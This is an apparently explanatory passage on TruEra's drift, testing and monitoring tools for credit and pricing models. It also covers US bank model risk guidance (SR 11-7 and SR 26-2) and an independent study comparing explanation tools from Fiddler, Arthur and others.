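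MSI had the same role as the Population Stability Index (PSI), which banks use for traditional scorecards. To calculate PSI, an analyst divides the scores into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a bin's share of the baseline cases and q is its share of the new cases. If there are only two bins, split at a score of 0.5, and the lower bin's share rises from 50% to 60%, PSI is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.04.

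PSI does not change when scores move within a bin. If the baseline scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the new ones are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, PSI with these two bins is zero, while MSI is 0.05. PSI also cannot be calculated when a bin is empty, because the formula then requires the logarithm of zero or a division by zero. The free software package *stability* uses ten bins by default and replaces an empty bin's share with 0.0001. A bin that falls from 10% of cases to none then adds 0.69 to the index, compared with 0.46 if the replacement value were 0.001.

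MSI avoids these choices, but it has the same units as the score, so a limit that suits probabilities will not suit log-odds. The Wasserstein distance is also sensitive to outliers, as *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide from the monitoring software maker NannyML, points out. TruEra described MSI as the average change in scores, which is slightly misleading because the two datasets usually contain different people. It also cautioned that a high MSI does not necessarily mean a model is unstable.

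Later documentation gave the measures new names, Model Score Drift and Feature Influence Drift. TruEra's *Drift* page let analysts choose between the Wasserstein distance, PSI and the difference of means, so a drift figure from the later software is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the analyst chose.

### Three changes that test the measures

The measures respond differently to three simple changes:

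| Change | Raw input drift | FII | MSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature the model ignores shifts | Yes | 0 | 0 | Same |
| Two influences shift by +0.1 and −0.1 | Yes | 0.1 for each | 0 | May change |
| Inputs keep their values but predict different outcomes | No | 0 | 0 | Changes |

TruEra promoted its approach for cases where a model ignores the feature that changed. In an article on "consequential" drift, it described a fraud model whose number of Safari browser users suddenly quadrupled. If the model treats Safari users like everyone else, the change barely affects it, and an alarm about the raw input would waste the team's time. QII gives an unused feature zero influence, so FII stays at zero. But the change could still come from a broken data feed, which the team may want to repair before another model uses it.

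Two influences can cancel out when, for example, inflation raises both incomes and debts. Suppose higher incomes raise everyone's score by 0.1 and higher debts lower it by 0.1. The model now receives incomes and debts that were rare in its training data. MSI is zero, but FII reveals the change.

In the last case, the applicants look the same as before, but those with a predicted default risk of 5% now default 15% of the time. This is called concept drift. Neither measure can detect it, because scores and influences depend only on the model and its inputs. The bank needs outcome labels, the records of who repaid, which may arrive months or years later. TruEra offered an estimate of accuracy for use until then, which can show that applicants are shifting towards groups the model predicts badly. But the estimate assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed, so it cannot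 reveal concept drift. Once the labels arrive, a large difference between estimated and actual accuracy is a sign of concept drift.

TruEra's *Python SDK Tutorial* used a model of Californian house prices to show how the software finds the cause of drift. The tutorial added ten years to the age of every house in the test data, and the software correctly ranked house age as the main contributor to the drift, with 51% of the total. Median income came second with 27%, although its values had not been changed. One likely reason is that the model combines age and income, so a change in one alters the influence of the other. A large contribution to drift did not mean that the model was performing worse. Its typical error was about 3% lower on the altered data than on the training data, where the tutorial had deliberately corrupted some prices.

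### Comparing models

TruEra's test harness supported four types of test: performance, fairness, stability (drift in scores) and feature importance. An analyst could, for example, set a test to give a warning if a model's accuracy was below 85% and to fail the model if it was below 82%, or set limits relative to another model or data split. The feature importance test counted features with very little influence, so it could have flagged the removable inputs in Standard Chartered's model.

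Once an analyst had defined a test, the software could apply it to every later split and protected group. It could also create some tests automatically. The default performance test gave a warning whenever a model did worse on a new split than on its training data. Most models do slightly worse on data they were not trained on, so this test would often give warnings about normal results. Setting sensible limits took some thought. On one page of its own instructions, TruEra suggested an accepted range of 0.8 to 1.25 for AUC "as per the four-fifths rule", although AUC cannot exceed 1 and does not measure fairness.

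The leaderboard listed all the models in a project with their performance on each split and their test results. According to TruEra's *Model Leaderboard*, it was not meaningful until someone had defined at least one test. From the leaderboard, an analyst could open a model's results, colour-coded green, yellow or red, and compare them with those of other versions. The leaderboard did not determine which model to use when one had a higher AUC and another had a better fairness ratio.

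TruEra's *Interesting/High-Error Segments* describes a greedy search for groups of cases with high error, which built each group by choosing the most promising feature at each step instead of trying every combination. One setting controlled how much a group's size counted. In the earlier example of 30,000 test borrowers, a search by average error would pick out the 1,000 with very large balances, whose error rate was 40%, compared with 3% for the others. A search by total error would favour the others, because they account for 870 errors and the borrowers with large balances for 400. A search through many possible groups will find some that have high error by chance, so an analyst should check any group it finds on new data.

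The software could then show which features contributed most to the difference in error between training and test data. It also marked possible overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. According to TruEra's *Performance Diagnostics*, it flagged a case if a feature's value was in a range with less than 3% of the data and its influence was in the top 5%. These cases are worth checking, but the rule can also flag a rare value that really matters, such as an exceptionally large debt.

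### From an alert to a cause

Diagnostics worked with fixed splits, so a test result always referred to the same cases. Monitoring added all live data to one growing dataset. Each prediction had an ID, which the software used to attach the label once the outcome was known.

TruEra's *ML Monitoring, Debugging, and Reporting* uses a hypothetical case to show how the two products fitted together. A retailer that prices its products with a model introduces new product codes, but the model's data feed still reads the old table, and the predictions get worse. Monitoring could count codes that did not appear in the baseline data, but it would miss this fault because the old codes did appear there. The retailer would have to detect it from the model's errors.

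Someone first has to set up an alert. TruEra's *Setting Up Alerts and Notifications* lists the choices, including the metric, the limit, the time window and how often to check. The retailer might ask for an email if the average percentage error over the past day stays above 15% for six hours, with a check every hour. The software then automatically matches actual prices to predictions, calculates the error and sends the email. Choosing the limit is the hard part. When it launched Monitoring, TruEra wrote that it was difficult to find drift limits that catch real problems without sending teams on pointless searches.

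The person who receives the email has to judge whether the problem is real. TruEra's *Exploring Dashboard Panels* advises checking that labels exist for the period, because they can arrive later than the predictions. If only the fastest-selling products have labels so far, the measured error may not represent the rest. The person then chooses the start and end of the suspect period and saves it as a filter. Diagnostics can treat this period as a split and compare it with the training data.

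The software then calculates how much each feature contributed to the rise in error and ranks product codes first. At this point the team that runs the model often hands the problem to the data scientists who built it. The ranking shows them where to look, but they have to trace the feed to find out that it reads an outdated table.

Influence drift was mainly a tool for this later stage. TruEra promised in its overview of Monitoring to track it, but the standard panels described in *Dashboard Panels* cover drift only in inputs, scores and labels. A team that relied on those panels could miss two influences that cancel each other out, unless it also watched the inputs.

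The retailer can fix the fault by connecting the feed to the new table, but not by retraining the model. For other kinds of drift, TruEra's *How do you debug and address model drift?* suggests retraining on newer data, removing a feature or replacing its values with their earlier average. It recommends keeping the unchanged model as a baseline to check whether the fix helped. TruEra also advised teams to run the full set of tests on the repaired model, to make sure it performs well overall and not just on the problem that triggered the alert.

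## Bank model risk rules, and the comparison with Fiddler and Arthur

TruEra's software could help a bank find a fault in a model, but people at the bank still had to decide whether to use the model. Organising such decisions is called model risk management. While TruEra was in business, the main US guidance for banks on this practice was SR 11-7, issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks.

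### What SR 11-7 expected of banks

The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Both the loan model in the earlier example and a traditional scorecard fit this definition. The inputs can include expert judgement if the output is a number.

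Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. A model may contain an error, such as a faulty calculation, or a bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a model of salaried borrowers to the self-employed.

The main safeguard is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives. Even a well-trained, impartial reviewer achieves little if the lending department can ignore the findings.

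TruEra had tools for all three parts of model validation set out in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011): conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

### Validation with TruEra's software

Validators assess conceptual soundness by reviewing the evidence for a model's design, data and choice of features. TruEra's influence plots could help a credit expert spot relationships that make no sense, as in the earlier debt-to-income example.

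The regulators also expected sensitivity analysis, in which validators make small changes to the inputs and check that the score moves by a reasonable amount. Influences do not replace this, because they compare an applicant with a group of other cases and do not directly show how the score changes if income falls by 1%. Validators also had to judge whether the training data represented the bank's own customers. TruEra could measure the difference between two datasets, but a person had to decide whether that difference mattered.

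Ongoing monitoring checks that the bank is running the model correctly and that the model still suits current customers and markets. TruEra Monitoring covered much of this with its alerts for errors and drift, but banks also had to control and log changes to the model's code and study overrides, the cases where staff reject the model's output. If loan officers overturn many refusals and those borrowers repay, the model probably needs revision. A monitoring tool can detect this pattern only if the bank records the overrides.

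Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, does this for a period whose data wasn't used to build the model. Suppose a bank makes 2,000 loans, each with a predicted default risk of 5%, so it expects 100 defaults. If borrowers default independently, there is a 95% chance that the number will be between about 81 and 119, and 130 defaults would be reason to investigate. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the realistic range is wider.

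TruEra's software could make this comparison once the bank had the outcomes, and its test harness could apply the same limits to each new period. The regulators did not accept tests on held-back data, such as the test split, as a substitute for back-testing. They also wanted early-warning measures for loans that take years to mature. TruEra's estimated accuracy could serve as one, although it could not detect concept drift.

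TruEra's *Trustworthy AI in banking* advertised shorter validation times and "automated compliance" with changing regulatory expectations, but gave no figures for the time saved. Automated compliance was too strong a promise, because much of SR 11-7 concerns people's duties.

### Independence, approval and accountability

Validators generally had to be people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the checks, but an independent party had to review that work critically. TruEra's software made it easy for a validator to rerun the developers' tests. But a validator who also accepted the developers' comparison data and test limits would mostly be repeating their work instead of challenging it.

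If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the regulators expected the bank to withhold the model or tightly restrict its use until the deficiencies were fixed. This required staff with the authority to overrule the lending department. TruEra's test harness could mark a model as failed, but only against limits the bank had chosen, and it did not stop anyone from using a failed model.

The bank also remained responsible for its models. The business unit that owned a model was accountable for its use and performance, and the board of directors was ultimately responsible for the framework. Internal auditors had to check that the process worked. The bank needed an inventory of all its models, including those under development or recently retired, whereas TruEra's leaderboard listed the models in one project.

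TruEra's software may have needed validation too. QII arguably meets the Federal Reserve and OCC's definition of a model, because it uses a statistical method to turn data into numerical estimates, although the regulators did not mention explanation software. They expected vendors to provide test results and disclose limitations. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank had to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other products. For example, it could run QII and SHAP on the same cases. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor closed or stopped supporting the product. This became a concern for TruEra's customers when Snowflake agreed to buy TruEra's technology.

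None of this shows that a particular customer used TruEra to follow SR 11-7. Standard Chartered's pilot also isn't evidence of how the software performed under US supervision, because the bank did not say where it tested its models.

### The replacement of SR 11-7 in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or activities beyond traditional community banking.

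The new definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The regulators also left out generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. Other machine learning models remain in scope, including the credit and fraud models that TruEra's two main products examined. The large language model applications that TruEra turned to in its last years would be out of scope, but banks still have to choose suitable controls for such systems.

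SR 26-2 does not set enforceable standards. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), non-compliance alone will not lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor model risk management results in a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

The new guidance, SR 26-2, also drops SR 11-7's call for a review of each model at least once a year and sets no fixed interval. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before completing its validation, with extra controls such as limits on its use.

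The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now mention interpretability measures as a practical option for evaluating conceptual soundness when a model's theory is hard to assess. TruEra sold this kind of analysis, but the agencies do not recommend a method or say how accurate it must be.

Banks still have to validate vendor products, using their own staff or outside experts, even when the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. They need to understand the product's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its results and justify any customisation. Unlike SR 11-7, the new guidance does not mention contingency plans for losing a vendor.

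The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. It announced that the three agencies would soon request information about banks' use of AI, so more changes may follow.

### Insurers and the Singapore project

SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 apply to banking organisations, while US insurers answer mainly to state regulators. Those regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which adopted principles on AI in August 2020. TruEra's *Trustworthy AI in Insurance* quotes a passage recommending that insurers manage risks such as unfair discrimination throughout an AI system's life.

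TruEra offered insurers much the same functions it offered banks, applied to pricing, underwriting and claims. An insurer could check whether a pricing model relied on prohibited information, directly or through a proxy, or monitor a model that sorts incoming claims. TruEra's *The AI opportunity* also describes taking features found by a complex model and adding them to a simpler logistic regression to make it more accurate. An insurer could then keep a model that its actuaries can read directly. TruEra reported working with insurers on pricing, discounts and underwriting support, but gave no names or results.

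In February 2022 the Monetary Authority of Singapore announced five white papers on how financial firms can apply its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The papers came from the Veritas consortium, a group of 27 industry members. Standard Chartered, HSBC and TruEra developed the method for assessing transparency. The method helps a firm decide whether a model's predictions need explaining, to whom and in how much detail. The three companies applied it to credit scoring and customer marketing.

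The project shows that a regulator's consortium valued TruEra's expertise, but it did not test TruEra's products. Accenture and Bank of China, with support from other banks, developed the consortium's free software toolkit, which automated fairness measurements. HSBC took part in the project, but that does not make it a TruEra customer, and TruEra's founders did not name it as one in 2024.

### TruEra, Fiddler and Arthur

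Fiddler and Arthur sold competing software for monitoring and explaining models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) includes short profiles that the two firms wrote about themselves. The profiles give few technical details about the products.

The study itself reveals a little more about their explanation methods. All seven participating companies ranked the most important features of the same credit models, and they used four types of method between them:

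- SHAP.
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's error changes.
- Counterfactual explanations, which look for changes to a case that would change the model's decision.

Fiddler and Arthur must each have used at least one of these, but the study does not disclose which. In the table, "not stated" means that a firm's profile lacks the information; the product may still have had the function.

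| | TruEra | Fiddler | Arthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | QII and SHAP | One or more of the four types above | One or more of the four types above |
| Fairness | Disparate impact ratio; 18 measures listed for classification models | "Responsible AI practices"; measures not stated | Measured fairness and reduced bias; measures not stated |
| Drift | Wasserstein distance, PSI or difference of means | Offered monitoring; drift measure not stated | Not stated |
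| Development or production | Both, in separate products | Both, in one platform | Not stated |
| Deployment | Customer's own servers or private cloud (2020) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Customers | Eight named in 2024, including Standard Chartered | Not stated | Not stated |

The clearest difference is that TruEra sold separate products for development and production, while Fiddler advertised a single environment for both. Arthur emphasised its research and its work on images, language and bias. The profiles date from 2023 at the latest, so Fiddler's and Arthur's products may be different in 2026.

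### How the FinRegLab and Stanford study worked

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, carried out the study with researchers from Stanford University. It tested tools from Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI, along with free software. TruEra did not take part.

The researchers used records from a large US credit bureau to predict whether credit card applicants would default within two years. They divided more than 600,000 records about equally between training and test data. They built two simple models with 44 features, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and two complex models with 652 features, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network. The XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.820 for the logistic regression.

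The study assessed whether the tools identified features that matter to the model (fidelity), whether different tools identified the same features (consistency), and whether the information helped someone complete a task (usability). Because nobody knew the true reasons for the models' predictions, Blattner and colleagues compared the tools with one another and with features chosen at random.

US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, usually no more than four. Most of the companies therefore named the four features that counted most against each of 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10%. The researchers checked the answers in two ways. They looked for another applicant with similar values for those four features. If the features explain the refusal, the model should reject this "neighbour" too. They also improved the values of the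 four features and counted how many applicants the model would then approve.

| Tools | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Approved after changes, logistic regression | Approved after changes, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| Random features | 27% | 33% | 2% | 2% |

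A low percentage is better in the neighbour columns and a high one in the approval columns. For the complex models, SHAP was clearly better than LIME, which did little better than chance. For the logistic regression, LIME did worse in the neighbour test but better in the approval test.

The results also depended on how a company used SHAP. The SHAP tools in the table selected the features that raised predicted risk the most. Other tools ranked features by absolute value, which can list something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With the worst of these tools, the complex models accepted 24% of the neighbours. A bank using TruEra's influences for refusal letters would also have had to check whether each influence raised or lowered predicted risk.

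### Agreement between tools and advice to applicants

On average, two SHAP tools agreed on 2.4 of the four reasons for the logistic regression but only 1.3 for the complex models. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same applicant mostly different reasons.

Much of this disagreement came from closely related features. When the companies listed the ten features that most influenced a complex model overall, pairs of SHAP responses agreed on only 2.7. After the researchers grouped features into broad types of credit information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement rose to 8.0. Some of the increase was automatic because there were few types to choose from, but responses based on permutation importance reached only 4.0. The result supports Cickovic and Serafino's advice to explain related features together.

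The tools were much less successful at telling applicants how to win approval within a year. With the suggested changes, the logistic regression would have approved 80% of the rejected applicants on average, compared with 36% for XGBoost and 27% for the larger neural network. One tool reached 98% for XGBoost, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person. Across the four models, 25% to 43% of the suggested changes were outside the range that people in the data had achieved.

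### Evidence on drift and fairness

One experiment tested an idea similar to TruEra's influence drift. The researchers built models on data from 2012 and applied them to data from 2010 and 2015, and the AUC of the complex models fell by 0.014. They then resampled the 2012 data so that ten selected features had the same distribution as in the 2010 and 2015 data, and measured how much of the fall in AUC this reproduced.

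The ten features whose importance had changed most reproduced 71% of the fall, compared with 36% for the ten whose values had changed most and 9% for ten random features. This supports TruEra's view that changes in influence are a better guide to performance than changes in raw inputs, but the evidence is limited. Only two responses used changes in importance, and they compared overall importance scores, whereas TruEra compared full distributions. For the simple models, they also exaggerated the change in average scores by more than a factor of two. In another test, which allowed the relationship between features and defaults to change as well, no approach was clearly best.

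The fairness results are less favourable to rankings like TruEra's. A workshop paper with the same title, by Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), describes how the companies tried to produce less discriminatory models. Two responses removed the features that contributed most to disparities, which made the models' predictions much less accurate without making the models significantly fairer. The analyst in TruEra's tutorial had a similar difficulty after removing sex from the inputs.

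Automated searches worked better. In one of them, the training algorithm maximised a combined target:

predictive performance − w × disparity

The larger the weight w, the more accuracy the algorithm gives up to reduce disparity. A lender can train models with different weights and choose among them. But this method uses protected characteristics during training, and Blattner and colleagues report that some lenders avoid such methods for fear of breaking the ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex.

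### Why nobody can rank the three products

The study cannot show whether Fiddler was better than Arthur, because the researchers hid the companies' names and changed the labels from one part of the report to another. It also cannot show how TruEra compares with either company. Its SHAP results are relevant because TruEra offered SHAP, and QII often estimated the same quantity, but the study shows that performance depends on how a company implements a method.

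In 2023 Blattner and colleagues knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools for consumer lending, so no known independent test ranks TruEra, Fiddler and Arthur. A bank can run the neighbour test on any tool it is considering. The test requires only the bank's own model, a set of past applicants and the tool's list of reasons.
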